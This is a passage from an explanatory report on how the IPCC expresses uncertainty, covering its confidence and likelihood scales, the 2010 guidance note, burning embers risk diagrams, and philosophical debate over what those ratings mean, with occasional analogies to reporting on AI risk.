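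Other statements were too vague to be wrong. Working Group II had expressed very high confidence that some future impacts of climate change would harm nearly all European regions and challenge many economic sectors. Many of the 71 conclusions in the section of its summary on future impacts gave no date or climate scenario. The committee worried that authors could always reach very high confidence by making a claim vaguer. It noted that the words "up to" arguably made even the African figure certain to be true. An AI company could do the same by expressing very high confidence that its model "may assist some malicious actors in some circumstances".

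The committee made six recommendations about uncertainty:

- Every working group should rate evidence and agreement in its summary, and may add probabilities where appropriate.
- Authors should give a "traceable account" of how they arrived at each rating.
- They should assign probabilities only to well-defined outcomes, with sufficient evidence, and explain where the probability comes from.
- They should not use the confidence scale to give subjective probabilities for ill-defined outcomes.
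- The likelihood scale should use numbers as well as words.
- Where practical, authors should obtain probabilities for key results through formal expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting experts' judgements.

The committee also doubted that the IPCC needed two numerical scales. It pointed out that one could have very high confidence that a pair of fair dice is extremely unlikely to show two sixes, but questioned why one would not simply say that two sixes are extremely unlikely. It thought the likelihood scale should suffice, because authors should not give a probability unless they were confident in the evidence.

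### The 2010 guidance

The IPCC had started to revise its rules before the review appeared on 30 August 2010. Authors and officials from all three working groups met near Stanford on 6–7 July and completed the new guidance in November. The result is the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). In replies published with the IPCC's *Annex A* (2010), the leaders of the working groups explained how the note dealt with each of the review's recommendations.

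The IPCC's 2010 guidance note incorporated most of the criticism of the 2005 rules. It kept the confidence scale but removed its numbers, so that nobody could read "high confidence" as a probability. This solved the problem of putting odds on vague statements, but it also removed a way to test the ratings. Under the 2005 rules, a critic could in principle have collected a hundred "high confidence" statements and checked whether about eighty turned out to be true.

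The leaders promised to show readers the likelihood scale's percentages more often, which is a weaker commitment than printing them beside each term. They encouraged formal elicitation "when appropriate".

The new procedure starts with evidence and agreement. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, considering its type, amount, quality and consistency. It is generally most robust when several independent lines of good evidence point the same way. They rate agreement as low, medium or high. The combination determines what they may report next:

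| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Confidence or probability if possible | Confidence or probability if possible | Confidence or probability |
| **Medium agreement** | No explicit rule | No explicit rule | Confidence or probability if possible |
| **Low agreement** | Evidence and agreement terms only | No explicit rule | Confidence or probability if possible |

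When authors cannot assign a level of confidence or a probability, they give the evidence and agreement terms themselves, such as "limited evidence, high agreement". The three cells without an explicit rule include the centre of the grid, where many findings probably fall. For findings in these cells, authors have to rely on the general principle that more evidence and more agreement mean more confidence.

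Confidence is a single judgement about whether a finding is valid, based on the ratings for evidence and agreement. It has five levels, from very low to very high. No formula converts a pair of ratings into a level, so two teams with medium evidence and high agreement may choose different levels. Mastrandrea and colleagues call this flexibility. They want authors to present findings with low or very low confidence only in areas of major concern, and to explain carefully why. A count of the confidence ratings in an IPCC summary will therefore miss many of the things its authors were unsure of.

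Likelihood is for uncertainty that authors can quantify, whether from statistics, models or experts' views. The full list of terms includes three that AR4's authors had used without authorisation and that the 2010 note allows "when appropriate":

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely (optional) | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
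| More likely than not (optional) | More than 50%, up to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely (optional) | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Most of the ranges overlap. An outcome with a probability of 97% is extremely likely, very likely, likely and more likely than not. Authors should use the term that conveys the most information, which here would normally be "extremely likely". If they write only "likely", they may mean that the probability is around 70%, or that it is at least 66% and they can't be more precise. The InterAcademy Council had objected that an outcome with a 55% chance is both "more likely than not" and "about as likely as not". The IPCC kept that overlap and added that the boundaries are "fuzzy". Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer authors to give a numerical range or a full distribution instead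 of these terms when they have enough information.

People who discuss a question together tend to converge on one view and become too sure of it, so the IPCC guidance note suggests that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts. Authors should also consider stating both the chance of harm and the chance of avoiding it, because readers react more negatively to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving. If one finding depends on another, they should rate their certainty in each separately. For example, they might be very sure that the collapse of an ice sheet would flood coastal cities but much less sure that the collapse will happen. Separate ratings would also help with AI scenarios in which severe harm follows from a capability that no model has yet shown.

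### When authors may give a probability

The note sets out six situations, lettered A to F, according to how much authors know about a quantity or event. It adapts a similar list from 2005:

| | What the authors know | What they should report |
|---|---|---|
| A | The variable is ambiguous, or the processes behind it are poorly known or not measurable | Evidence and agreement only |
| B | Whether it will rise or fall, but not by how much | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
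| C | Its order of magnitude | The same as B, with separate ratings for any assumption that strongly affects the result |
| D | A range | A likelihood or probability for the range if possible, otherwise confidence only |
| E | The probability of an event or a range of outcomes | A likelihood |
| F | A full probability distribution | The distribution as a graph, or a set of percentiles |

In every case, the chapter must contain a traceable account of the evidence and agreement, which lets a sceptical reader follow a two-word rating in the summary back to the studies.

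For E and F, confidence in the probability "should be" high or very high, and authors then need not mention it. A bare "very likely" in an IPCC report therefore implies that the evidence behind it is good. The IPCC's reply to the InterAcademy Council allows a probability only when confidence is high or very high, but the note is less clear. It lets authors leave out the level of confidence if it is high or very high, which implies that they could give a probability with medium confidence as long as they stated that confidence. AR6 later did this.

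The restriction is sensible when a model produces a precise number from doubtful assumptions. If ten climate models all give an outcome a 95% chance but leave out the same important process, the real chance may differ from 95%. The InterAcademy Council made the related point about Working Group III's cost estimates that when economic models rest on different assumptions, the spread of their results is not a margin of error around one correct answer.

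Sometimes the evidence is so strong that a rating would only get in the way. Authors may then state a finding as a fact.

### Climate sensitivity, step by step

AR6's estimate of climate sensitivity shows how the rules work together. Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled and stayed at that level. Working Group I estimated it at about 3°C in 2021. The reconstruction below follows the order of the 2010 note, though the real discussions were no doubt less orderly.

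**A claim needs a defined quantity.** Climate sensitivity is the temperature change, in degrees, for a stated change in carbon dioxide, so a claim about it can be wrong. It meets the InterAcademy Council's test of a well-defined outcome.

**Rating the evidence.** The assessment of climate sensitivity used four lines of evidence. The first was the study of processes that amplify or dampen warming, such as changes in clouds. The others were temperature measurements since the nineteenth century, evidence of climates in the distant past, and "emergent constraints", which are relationships across climate models between sensitivity and something that scientists can observe. The four are not completely independent, because several draw on climate models, but together they would count as robust evidence.

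Assessors rate how well the lines of evidence agree, and Working Group I found high agreement. Newer climate models ran warmer on average than the other evidence supported, and the group did not simply adopt the models' average.

Robust evidence with high agreement falls in the top right corner of the grid, where authors may report either confidence or a probability.

**Choose the level of precision.** The authors had enough information to assign probabilities to ranges (situation E), which is more precise than giving only a direction or an order of magnitude. They judged climate sensitivity likely to be 2.5–4°C, very likely to be 2–5°C, and virtually certain to exceed 1.5°C.

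These terms mean there is at least a 66% chance that the true value lies between 2.5°C and 4°C, and at least a 90% chance that it lies between 2°C and 5°C. If the probabilities are exactly 66% and 90%, there is a 24% chance that the value lies inside the wider range but outside the narrower one, and a 10% chance that it lies outside both. If that 10% is split evenly between values below 2°C and values above 5°C, the chance of more than 5°C is about 5%.

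**Readers should check the confidence behind each probability.** The evidence counted strongly against very low values but could not rule out values above 5°C. The summary therefore states high confidence in the other limits but only medium confidence in the upper limit of 5°C. Readers who care most about the worst outcomes can see from this that the one-in-twenty figure is the least certain part of the estimate.

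**The rules require a traceable account.** For example, the chapter on the Earth's energy budget goes through the lines of evidence one by one and explains how the authors combined them.

AR4 had faced the same problem in 2007. It gave a likely range of 2–4.5°C, considered values below 1.5°C very unlikely, and said that values substantially higher than 4.5°C "cannot be excluded", a phrase that belongs to neither scale. Mastrandrea and Mach read the phrase as a sign of little confidence in any probability for such values. AR6's "medium confidence" was clearer because it applied a defined term to a particular number, but readers still have to decide how much less to trust a medium-confidence limit than a high-confidence one.

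### AR6 and the seventh cycle

AR6 kept the 2010 scales. Janzwood notes in *Confident, likely, or both* that the IPCC had not updated the framework despite complaints about its inconsistent use in AR5.

Working Group III refused to use confidence levels in AR4 but attached them to most of the findings in its AR6 summary. Mastrandrea and Mach had expected a scale without numbers to suit research on human choices better, and they seem to have been right.

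AR6 also used more plain statements of fact. In AR4, Working Group I wrote that human greenhouse gas emissions were "very likely" the cause of most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century. In AR6, the group wrote that it was "unequivocal" that human influence had warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. The later claim is more certain partly because it is less specific. AR6 gave the amount of human-caused warming separately, as a likely range of 0.8–1.3°C between the late nineteenth century and the 2010s.

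Working Group I was also more willing to report dangerous outcomes that it could not assess with much confidence. For a future with very high emissions, it gave a likely sea level rise of 0.63–1.01 metres by 2100, with medium confidence. It added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out, because scientists do not understand ice sheets well enough. The 2010 note had reserved low confidence for cases like this, where omitting the finding would mislead people more than including it.

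The IPCC does not appear to have published new uncertainty guidance for the seventh cycle as of early December 2026. Working Group I has gone ahead with its first draft, which was open to expert reviewers from 10 August to 2 October, according to the IPCC (2026).

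## How burning embers diagrams are made and what critics say

IPCC authors draw burning embers diagrams to show in one picture how quickly the risks of climate change grow with warming. Confidence and likelihood terms describe one finding at a time, so without the diagrams a reader would have to piece this together from many findings.

### Reading an ember

An ember is a bar beside a scale of global warming, which usually starts from the average temperature of 1850–1900. The colour at each point on the bar shows the level of risk at that temperature. The IPCC has used four levels since AR5, which Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues (2025), in *Climate change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)*, define as follows:

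| Colour | Risk level | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| White | Undetectable | No impacts that scientists can detect and attribute to climate change |
| Yellow | Moderate | Impacts that scientists can detect and attribute to climate change with at least medium confidence |
| Red | High | Severe and widespread impacts |
| Purple | Very high | Very high risk of severe impacts that are irreversible or come from persistent hazards, with limited ability to adapt |

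Each colour fades into the next across a transition zone, which begins at the temperature where the authors think the risk starts to rise towards the next level and ends where they think it reaches that level. Each zone also has a confidence rating.

AR6's ember for large-scale singular events, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, turns from white to yellow between 0.7°C and 1°C (high confidence). It turns from yellow to red between 1.5°C and 2.5°C (medium confidence), and from red to purple between 2.5°C and 4°C (low confidence). At 2°C the bar is orange, which means the risk is between moderate and high.

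The criteria change as the scale goes up. The step from white to yellow depends on whether scientists can detect an effect and trace it to climate change, so better monitoring could turn part of an ember yellow without any change in the harm. The step to red depends on how severe and widespread the harm is. The step to purple also depends on whether people can reverse the harm or adapt to it.

### The five Reasons for Concern

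In the 1992 climate convention, governments promised to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but they did not define the word. The authors of the IPCC's third assessment wanted to help governments decide what was dangerous without deciding for them. They concluded that no single measure would do. A global total of money lost, for instance, lets gains in one country cancel out losses in another. They settled on five categories, the Reasons for Concern. The Met Office's *Reasons for concern* gives the temperatures at which AR6 placed the upper transitions:

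| Reason for Concern | What it covers | Moderate to high | High to very high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique and threatened systems | Distinctive ecosystems and human systems, such as coral reefs | Already under way | 1.2–2.0°C |
| Extreme weather events | Harm from heatwaves, floods, droughts and fires | 1.0–1.5°C | 1.8–2.5°C |
| Distribution of impacts | Uneven effects on regions and groups of people | 1.5–2.0°C | 2.0–3.5°C |
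| Global aggregate impacts | Worldwide totals, such as money, lives or species lost | 1.5–2.5°C | 2.5–4.5°C |
| Large-scale singular events | Abrupt, drastic or irreversible changes, such as dieback of the Amazon forest | 1.5–2.5°C | 2.5–4.0°C |

### From traffic lights to embers

The colours came from a 1991 diagram in which Vellinga and Swart drew the risks of warming as a traffic light. It changed from green to amber at 1°C above pre-industrial temperatures and to red at 2°C. *The Colour of Risk* (Mahony and Hulme, 2012) reports that the IPCC authors first tried a similar scheme, but replaced the green with white because green suggested that some warming was safe. They also considered blue for the economic gains that some studies expected from slight warming, but left it out because other studies found losses from the start.

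*Epistemic geographies of climate change* (Mahony, 2013) reports interviews with 13 scientists who had worked on versions of the diagram. One economist recalled that those working on the 2001 version were so tired of arguing that they ended up with "a bit more red than we actually had agreed on", and that they assumed nobody would take the diagram seriously. Others described the placement of the colours as "extremely conservative". These memories from about a decade later conflict, but none of the interviewees described calculating where the colours should go.

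The diagram appeared in the 2001 Summary for Policymakers, and government departments and campaigners reproduced it, but AR4 came out in 2007 without an updated version. The relevant chapter revised the Reasons for Concern in words. Late in the process, a few of its authors decided over dinner to propose a new figure for the summary. At the approval meeting in Brussels, Italy supported the figure because policymakers already knew the diagram, while Switzerland found it too vague. The United States asked for more time and suggested putting it in the synthesis report instead. The next day the meeting agreed to leave it out of the summary.

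Stephen Schneider, who had co-written the IPCC's first guidance on uncertainty and helped lead the AR4 chapter, blamed the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. He said they had called the figure "too much of a judgment", although the 2001 version had been a judgement too. The opponents also had a procedural argument, because the underlying chapter did not contain the figure. The figure was then offered to *Nature* and *Science*, where reviewers criticised its subjectivity. Joel Smith and colleagues published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2009.

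The diagram returned to the IPCC's reports in AR5, with purple as a new top level. AR5's synthesis report also contained the first embers for specific risks, some of which used sea level or carbon dioxide instead of temperature. In *IPCC reasons for concern regarding climate change risks* (2017), O'Neill, Oppenheimer and colleagues checked AR5's judgements against newer research and confirmed most of them.

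By the end of AR6, authors had drawn about 150 embers besides those for the Reasons for Concern, on subjects as narrow as warm-water corals and tourism in North America. Almost 90% of all embers date from the AR6 cycle, by Marbaix and colleagues' count. The chapters on Asia and on Central and South America have none. The Central and South America team drew some for a draft but removed them, citing difficulties with the elicitation method.

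### How authors place a transition

In 2001 the authors read the literature, discussed it at their meetings and agreed on where each colour should begin. *Burning Embers* (Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues, 2020) reports that they worked in whole degrees and kept no systematic record of their reasoning. They had little literature to draw on, and one author pointed at parts of the printed diagram and told Mahony that "we had no data points here at all".

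AR4 added explicit criteria for judging an impact, including its size, timing, persistence and reversibility, the potential for adaptation, how unevenly the harm falls, and how likely it is. The authors also listed a seventh criterion, the importance of what was at risk, but did not apply it because they thought policymakers should judge importance. In AR5, authors across Working Group II used similar criteria to identify 102 "key risks". The authors responsible for the embers sorted these risks into groups and used them to check their first placings.

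The IPCC's 2019 report on climate change and land went further by using a formal expert elicitation. Eight of its authors, from different chapters, regions and disciplines, worked from a shared database of evidence from more than 300 journal articles. They agreed in advance on what each risk level meant. For example, a risk was moderate if it was likely to affect fewer than a million people, or between 50 and 300 million hectares.

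Each expert then worked alone, giving a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate for every transition, with reasons. The group saw the pooled answers without names, and each expert could revise their own. In the last round, a facilitator led a discussion of each transition until the group agreed. The anonymous rounds come from the Delphi method, which is meant to stop one forceful person from swaying the rest. The group discussion resembles a method called SHELF.

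When experts used this procedure to assess the stability of food supplies, their answers moved closer together between the first and second rounds on two of the three transitions. Their answers on the transition from moderate to high risk hardly moved, and they had to settle it in discussion. A narrow transition zone is more useful to a policymaker, but the narrower the zone, the less confident the experts could be that the transition lay inside it, so a zone's width and confidence rating need to be read together.

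A report on the oceans and ice, also from 2019, used scores instead. It scored four kinds of low-lying coast, including rich cities and atoll islands. It added points for flooding, erosion, building density and other factors that raise the risk from sea-level rise, and subtracted points for protective measures such as sea walls. The total, from 0 to 75, determined the colour. Readers can check the scores more easily than a consensus, but the report did not collect independent judgements over several rounds, and Zommers and colleagues say the link between the scores and actual risk still needs validation.

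More than 110 authors from almost 40 countries contributed to the expert elicitation for AR6's Reasons for Concern. The Met Office, whose scientists advised on the Amazon, describes how experts used evidence to judge the risk of losing much of the forest at different temperatures. Observers had already recorded more tree deaths, a weaker carbon sink and longer fire seasons, though land clearance was partly responsible. Climate models projected drier conditions, especially from June to August, and much more burned land at higher temperatures. The experts concluded that the risk becomes moderate at about 1°C of warming (range 0.8–1.5°C), high at 2°C (1.5–3°C) and very high at 3°C (2.5–4°C).

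They combined this with similar judgements about ice sheets and coral reefs to place the transitions for large-scale singular events. The transition to high risk spans 1.5–2.5°C, a narrower range than the one for the Amazon alone. That may be reasonable, since a category can become high-risk as soon as one of its members does. But readers can't tell from the finished ember which of the three set its limits.

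### One category over two decades

Large-scale singular events moved further than any other category. In the 2001 diagram, this risk became high at about 5.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures. Later reports placed the transitions much lower:

| Report | Undetectable to moderate | Moderate to high | High to very high |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR5 (2014) | 0.6–1.6°C | 1.6–3.6°C | Not assessed |
| Special report on 1.5°C (2018) | Complete by 1°C | Complete by 2.5°C | Above 5°C |
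| AR6 (2022) | 0.7–1.0°C | 1.5–2.5°C | 2.5–4.0°C |

New evidence explains much of this. AR5 drew on research showing that ice sheets had shrunk substantially in the last warm period between ice ages, when the world was no more than 2°C warmer than before industrialisation. By 2018, observations suggested that part of the West Antarctic ice sheet was already becoming unstable. Zommers and colleagues, many of whom had helped to make the embers, conclude that advances in science account for most of the changes across all five categories, although they say a full analysis of the causes was beyond their review.

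Some evidence supports their view. If authors had simply become more alarmed with each report, every transition should have moved to lower temperatures. But up to 2018, the transitions for unique systems and for the distribution of impacts had barely moved. The risk from extreme weather even moved to slightly higher temperatures in AR5, probably because a risk counted as moderate in AR5 only if scientists could attribute the impacts to climate change. Changes in how scientists measure past warming explain little of the movement. Marbaix and colleagues estimate that these changes account for 0.08°C between AR5 and AR6, whereas several transitions moved by roughly 1°C.

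The transition to very high risk moved from above 5°C to 2.5–4°C in four years, and the reason is harder to establish. The Met Office credits the large amount of new research. But a different group of experts made the AR6 judgement, with low confidence, so the choice of experts may also have mattered. To separate the two effects, researchers could give the AR6 experts the 2018 literature and see where they place the transition.

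### Objections to the colours

Every ember contains value judgements, because someone has to decide how much harm counts as "severe". The diagram's creators considered it their job to judge how large a risk is, but left governments to judge whether it is acceptable. A US government reviewer of the 2001 chapter called the evidence on impacts "very speculative" and objected to the implication that it could guide policy. A German government reviewer complained that the diagram understated the danger, since corals were already bleaching and glaciers were already retreating.

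The authors' distinction is useful, but it does not make the colours neutral. Setting a threshold at a million people is a choice, and so is counting people and hectares rather than, say, languages or sacred sites. Mahony and Hulme think a perfectly objective assessment is impossible and that the authors are right to admit it. Because the land report publishes its thresholds, a reader who disagrees can at least see which number to change.

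Critics also objected that outsiders could not reproduce the early diagrams. The elicitation protocols are a direct response to this, and since 2018 the IPCC has published the temperatures behind each ember, which researchers previously had to measure from the pictures. But Marbaix and colleagues still had difficulty finding out why authors placed particular transitions where they did. Some chapters explain each transition, while others discuss the risk many pages away from the figure without mentioning the figure. In some cases the explanation may exist only in private records of the elicitation.

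Marbaix and colleagues offer a partial check on the Reasons for Concern. They gave each colour a number, from 0 for white to 3 for purple, and combined 121 embers for specific risks from the AR6 cycle, leaving out those that assumed high adaptation. The median risk rose from moderate to high between 1.5°C and about 2–2.3°C, close to AR6's results for the distribution of impacts and for global aggregate impacts. This suggests the broad categories reflect the detailed assessments. It is weaker evidence that the categories or the assessments are correct, because both depend on the judgement of IPCC authors reading much the same literature.

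The smooth colours may mislead as well. One of the original authors told Mahony that they had blurred the diagram so that nobody would treat it as an "on-off switch". But orange at 2°C may mean either that the risk lies between moderate and high, or that it is one or the other and the authors are unsure which. The first reading makes sense for crop losses that grow steadily. The second is more natural for an ice sheet that may start to collapse once it passes a threshold, and there a gentle gradient could give a false impression of gradual change. The bar also cannot show risk growing within a level, so a risk that has reached purple looks the same however much worse it becomes.

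A single global temperature also doesn't show who is harmed, or where. The geographer Diana Liverman made this criticism in 2009, according to Mahony and Hulme. One category covers the distribution of impacts, but a single bar for the whole world can't show which regions are worst off. The axis also doesn't show how fast the temperature rises, although people and ecosystems can adapt more easily to slow warming. The regional embers in AR6 are the IPCC's best answer so far. At around 3°C, they show risks about half a level higher on average than the global embers do. Marbaix and colleagues can't tell how much of that gap is real, because the regional embers leave out much of the world and count a risk several times if it is high in several regions.

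The last objection concerns the diagram's politics. Schneider attributed its exclusion from AR4 to the interests of fossil-fuel producers and users. Mahony finds this too simple and argues that American officials tend to expect numbers and proof of harm before they regulate, while German officials are more willing to act on early warnings, so the two groups interpret the diagram differently. *Climate change and the geographies of objectivity* (Mahony, 2015) adds that people used the diagram to argue both for and against the existence of a global threshold of danger.

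His account fits the review comments well, but it draws mainly on American and German examples. Schneider's account more easily explains why Saudi Arabia and Russia sided with the United States. Influence over the text was also uneven. Sixteen governments sent 274 comments on the AR4 chapter, and the United States sent 39% of the comments.

### Embers with and without adaptation

Early embers gave one level of risk for each temperature, and included exposure and vulnerability only as far as the underlying studies did. Readers could not see how people were assumed to be responding to the risk. The 2019 oceans report addressed this by drawing separate bars for two levels of response to sea-level rise. The lower level was little more than today's efforts, while the higher was an ambitious programme that included relocating people and was assumed to face few financial or political obstacles.

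AR6 used the idea more widely. Marbaix and colleagues calculate that, across the embers for human systems, high adaptation reduces the median risk at 2°C from high to moderate. For deaths and illness from heat, the 2018 report drew a single bar, without showing the assumption behind it about how well people would cope. On that bar, the risk between 1.5°C and 2.5°C ranged from just above moderate to high. AR6 drew three bars, for different levels of adaptation, and the range widened to between moderate and very high.

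These comparisons are still rough. Authors assessed only 29 of 112 risks at more than one level of adaptation, and drew no high-adaptation embers for ecosystems. They also had no agreed definition of "high adaptation". Some used a scenario in which governments work well and the population grows slowly. Slower population growth leaves fewer people exposed to the hazard, so the gap between two such embers includes the effect of lower exposure as well as that of adaptation.

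Burning embers diagrams can also show risks created by responses to climate change. The IPCC's land report includes a diagram of the risks that bioenergy crops pose to food and water supplies, with the area planted on the axis. The diagrams can therefore work without temperature, as any version for AI would have to.

### Evidence on how readers see the diagram

Zommers and colleagues reviewed almost twenty years of burning embers diagrams and reported no test of whether readers understand them. They discussed how to elicit better expert judgements in much more detail than how to communicate the results.

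The limited evidence on how people read the diagrams comes from those who happened to record their reactions. The diagram's creators found that many people took green to mean no risk. The German reviewer, who saw the 2001 diagram in grey, warned that a black-and-white copy made serious effects seem to begin only at 2–3°C. Scientific American reported that, in the 2009 version, risks to coral reefs and from extreme weather "become likely" at about 1°C above 1990 temperatures, which treats the level of risk shown by the colours as a probability.

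Even experts have treated the diagram as more precise than it was meant to be. The 2001 report warned that the temperatures were approximate and not absolute thresholds. But in 2004, Michael Mastrandrea and Schneider used the temperature at which each bar turned red as a threshold for dangerous climate change, and calculated that climate policy could cut the chance of crossing it from about 45% to almost zero.

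None of this shows how common such readings are. An experiment could show people an ember, ask them what orange at 2°C means and whether red means "probable" or "severe", and test whether the confidence marks change their answers.

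## Whether confidence and likelihood measure different things

The IPCC's 2010 rules let authors rate the same finding for both likelihood and confidence. "Very unlikely (medium confidence)" means that an outcome has at most a 10% chance of happening and that the support for this figure is moderate. Some philosophers and risk researchers doubt that these are two separate judgements, and IPCC authors disagree among themselves. If the scales overlap, someone assessing AI risk who used both would make a report longer but no more informative.

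### What "confidence" could mean

IPCC authors may use confidence as a substitute for a probability when they have no numbers. Wüthrich (2017), whose analysis Janzwood summarises, calls this the "substitutional" interpretation. Under this interpretation, both scales measure how far to trust a finding, and "very high confidence" means much the same as "very likely".

Wüthrich thinks a "non-substitutional" interpretation fits most IPCC statements better. For example, the IPCC's 2019 report on the oceans stated that Arctic sea ice had very likely shrunk in every month of the year since 1979. On the substitutional interpretation, its authors were at least 90% sure of this. On the non-substitutional interpretation, a particular study or set of models put the chance at 90% or more, and the authors still had to decide whether to believe that result and would use the confidence scale to report their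 decision.

*Climate Change Assessments: Confidence, Probability and Decision* (Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, 2017) treats confidence as a second-order judgement, meaning a judgement about a probability. Someone who has watched a coin land heads in about half of 1,000 tosses will put the chance of heads on the next toss at 50%. They may also say 50% about a coin they have never seen, but they should be much less confident in that answer.

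Climate sensitivity is a real example of this. The IPCC gave it the same likely range, 1.5–4.5°C, in 1990, 1995, 2001 and 2013. Helgeson, Bradley and Hill, in *Combining Probability with Qualitative Degree-of-Certainty Metrics in Assessment*, point out that the research behind the range grew a great deal over those years. The word "likely" alone would not have shown readers this growth.

A third possibility is that confidence describes how well scientists understand a subject. Several scientists who wrote the 2010 guidance later took this view, and in 2017 they proposed replacing the confidence scale with a rating of "scientific understanding". The rating would have five unranked categories (limited, emerging, medium, divergent and robust).

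The risk researchers Aven and Renn made a more basic criticism in 2015, arguing that the IPCC had never settled what it meant by probability. For a Bayesian, the strength of someone's belief in a claim is a probability, so it is odd to ask authors how confident they are in a finding and then forbid readers to treat the answer as a number. This problem is serious for the substitutional interpretation. It is less serious if confidence is a rating of the evidence behind a probability, because the same probability can have very different support, as in the example of the two coins.

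### What "likely" is a probability of

The likelihood scale is also ambiguous. In *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, Dethier (2023) traced some of the IPCC's likelihoods to the studies behind them and found two kinds of statistics.

AR5 stated that greenhouse gases had likely caused 0.5–1.3°C of warming between 1951 and 2010. That range came from two studies that used classical statistics and reported 90% confidence intervals. If scientists used such a method many times, about 90% of the intervals would contain the true value, but this does not mean that there is a 90% chance that this particular interval does. AR5's range for climate sensitivity came from Bayesian studies, which do give the probability that the value lies in a range, but only after the researchers choose a starting assumption.

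AR6 combined Bayesian and classical results in its likely range of 0.8–1.3°C for human-caused warming by the 2010s. It drew on three studies, which gave ranges of 0.89–1.17°C (Bayesian), 0.92–1.30°C (classical) and 0.94–1.22°C. The IPCC took the narrowest range, to a tenth of a degree, that covered all three, so the probability attached to it is neither Bayesian nor classical.

Dethier concludes that an IPCC likelihood is only a score between 0 and 1 for how well a claim fits the evidence, according to whichever method the authors thought best. This lets the IPCC compare studies without choosing between schools of statistics. The disadvantage is that nobody can safely use the score directly in a decision calculation, although policymakers might well want to.

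Authors also have two ways to deal with a method they don't fully trust. In the greenhouse gas example, the studies implied "very likely", and the authors downgraded this to "likely" to allow for errors that the statistics had missed. They could instead have kept "very likely" and lowered the confidence. Dethier sensibly suggests that authors change the likelihood if they have good reason to think the missing factor would weaken the finding, and lower the confidence if they don't know which way it would shift the result. This rule would suit AI evaluators, who often know that a short test understates what a model can do. They should raise their estimate of its capability, not just add "medium confidence" to an estimate they believe is too low.

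### How confidence could change a decision

Suppose an old dam stands upstream of Aldford, the town on the flood plain, and engineers judge it unlikely (0–33%) to fail in the next 50 years. A failure would cost the town $60 million, and a repair that removed the danger would cost $25 million. The council is cautious, so it compares the repair cost with the expected loss at the highest probability of failure it takes seriously.

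If the engineers have high confidence in their range, that probability is 33%. The expected loss is then about $20 million, and the council does not pay for the repair. If they have low confidence, the council can't rely on 33% as a ceiling. Suppose the engineers would have to widen the range to 0–50% to have high confidence in it. The expected loss could then be as much as $30 million, and the repair is worth the money.

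The council also owns a $6,000 statue on the river bank and could move it for $2,500. These amounts are one ten-thousandth of those for the town, so standard decision rules would give the same answer for both. But a councillor might reasonably accept a low-confidence estimate for the statue and not for the town.

| Decision | Confidence in "unlikely" | Range the council uses | Highest expected loss | Cost of prevention | Choice |
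|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the dam | High | 0–33% | $20m | $25m | Don't repair |
| Repair the dam | Low | 0–50% | $30m | $25m | Repair |
| Move the statue | Low | 0–33% | $2,000 | $2,500 | Leave it |

The council is following a model by Brian Hill, which Bradley and colleagues recommend for IPCC findings. The stakes determine how much confidence the decision-maker needs, which in turn determines how wide a range of probabilities to consider. The model needs only a ranking of confidence levels, which is all the IPCC provides. Several rival models require a number for each level.

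Not everyone would accept the council's caution. If the council took the middle of each range as its best estimate, the expected loss would be about $10 million or $15 million, and it would refuse the repair in both cases. The philosopher John Broome defends a similar approach to climate policy. He argues that people without firm probabilities should estimate them as well as they can and compare expected values. The confidence rating would still have some use under this approach, because low confidence suggests that a survey of the dam might change the estimate, and a survey probably costs much less than $25 million.

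The example depends on the engineers giving a second, wider range, which IPCC authors rarely do. In AR5, IPCC authors judged climate sensitivity very unlikely (0–10%) to exceed 6°C, with medium confidence. Bradley and colleagues invented a set of probability curves that fitted AR5's findings, and the upper limit of that probability rose from 10% to 20% when they required high confidence. The IPCC had published no such high-confidence figure. Bradley and colleagues found no case of IPCC authors rating the same outcome at two confidence levels, and they recommend doing so where the evidence allows. When authors report only one level, they are partly deciding how cautious their readers should be, which is a value judgement.

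Readers can sometimes work out a second range. In AR5, the IPCC had high confidence that there was at least a 66% probability that climate sensitivity was between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. This leaves a probability of at most about a third for all other values. Helgeson and colleagues show that the IPCC was therefore also committed, with high confidence, to a probability of at most about a third for values above 6°C. The two statements are consistent because authors can always have more confidence in a vaguer claim.

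Harris (2025), in *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, argues that the IPCC could not put this proposal into practice. IPCC authors would need a set of probability curves to sort by plausibility, and it is unclear what the curves would represent. They can't be objective chances, because the uncertainty about climate sensitivity comes mostly from incomplete knowledge rather than randomness in the climate. They could be the authors' own beliefs in light of all the evidence, but scientists have hardly ever worked these out. One of the first serious attempts for climate sensitivity appeared only in 2020, and most other climate variables are harder. Curves from published studies are also unsuitable, because each study typically uses only some of the evidence, so its curve may not represent anyone's considered view.

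Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) reply in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* that they had not committed themselves to any particular procedure, and that AR6 had used a version of the procedure Harris criticises. They blame "overzealous Bayesianism" for resistance to trading precision for confidence.

Harris is right that sorting curves would be impractical for most findings, but a less formal version looks feasible. Authors who have put a probability at 0–10% with medium confidence could ask themselves how much wider the range would have to be for them to have high confidence in it. AI evaluators could do the same. The larger difficulty, which Bradley and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody has shown that one team's "high confidence" equals another's. A minister comparing reports from two AI companies would have the same problem.

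### What IPCC authors do in practice

Janzwood counted the uncertainty terms in the IPCC's three special reports from 2018 and 2019, on 1.5°C of warming, land, and the oceans and ice. The count included the full chapters, whereas an earlier one covered only the summaries of AR4 and AR5.

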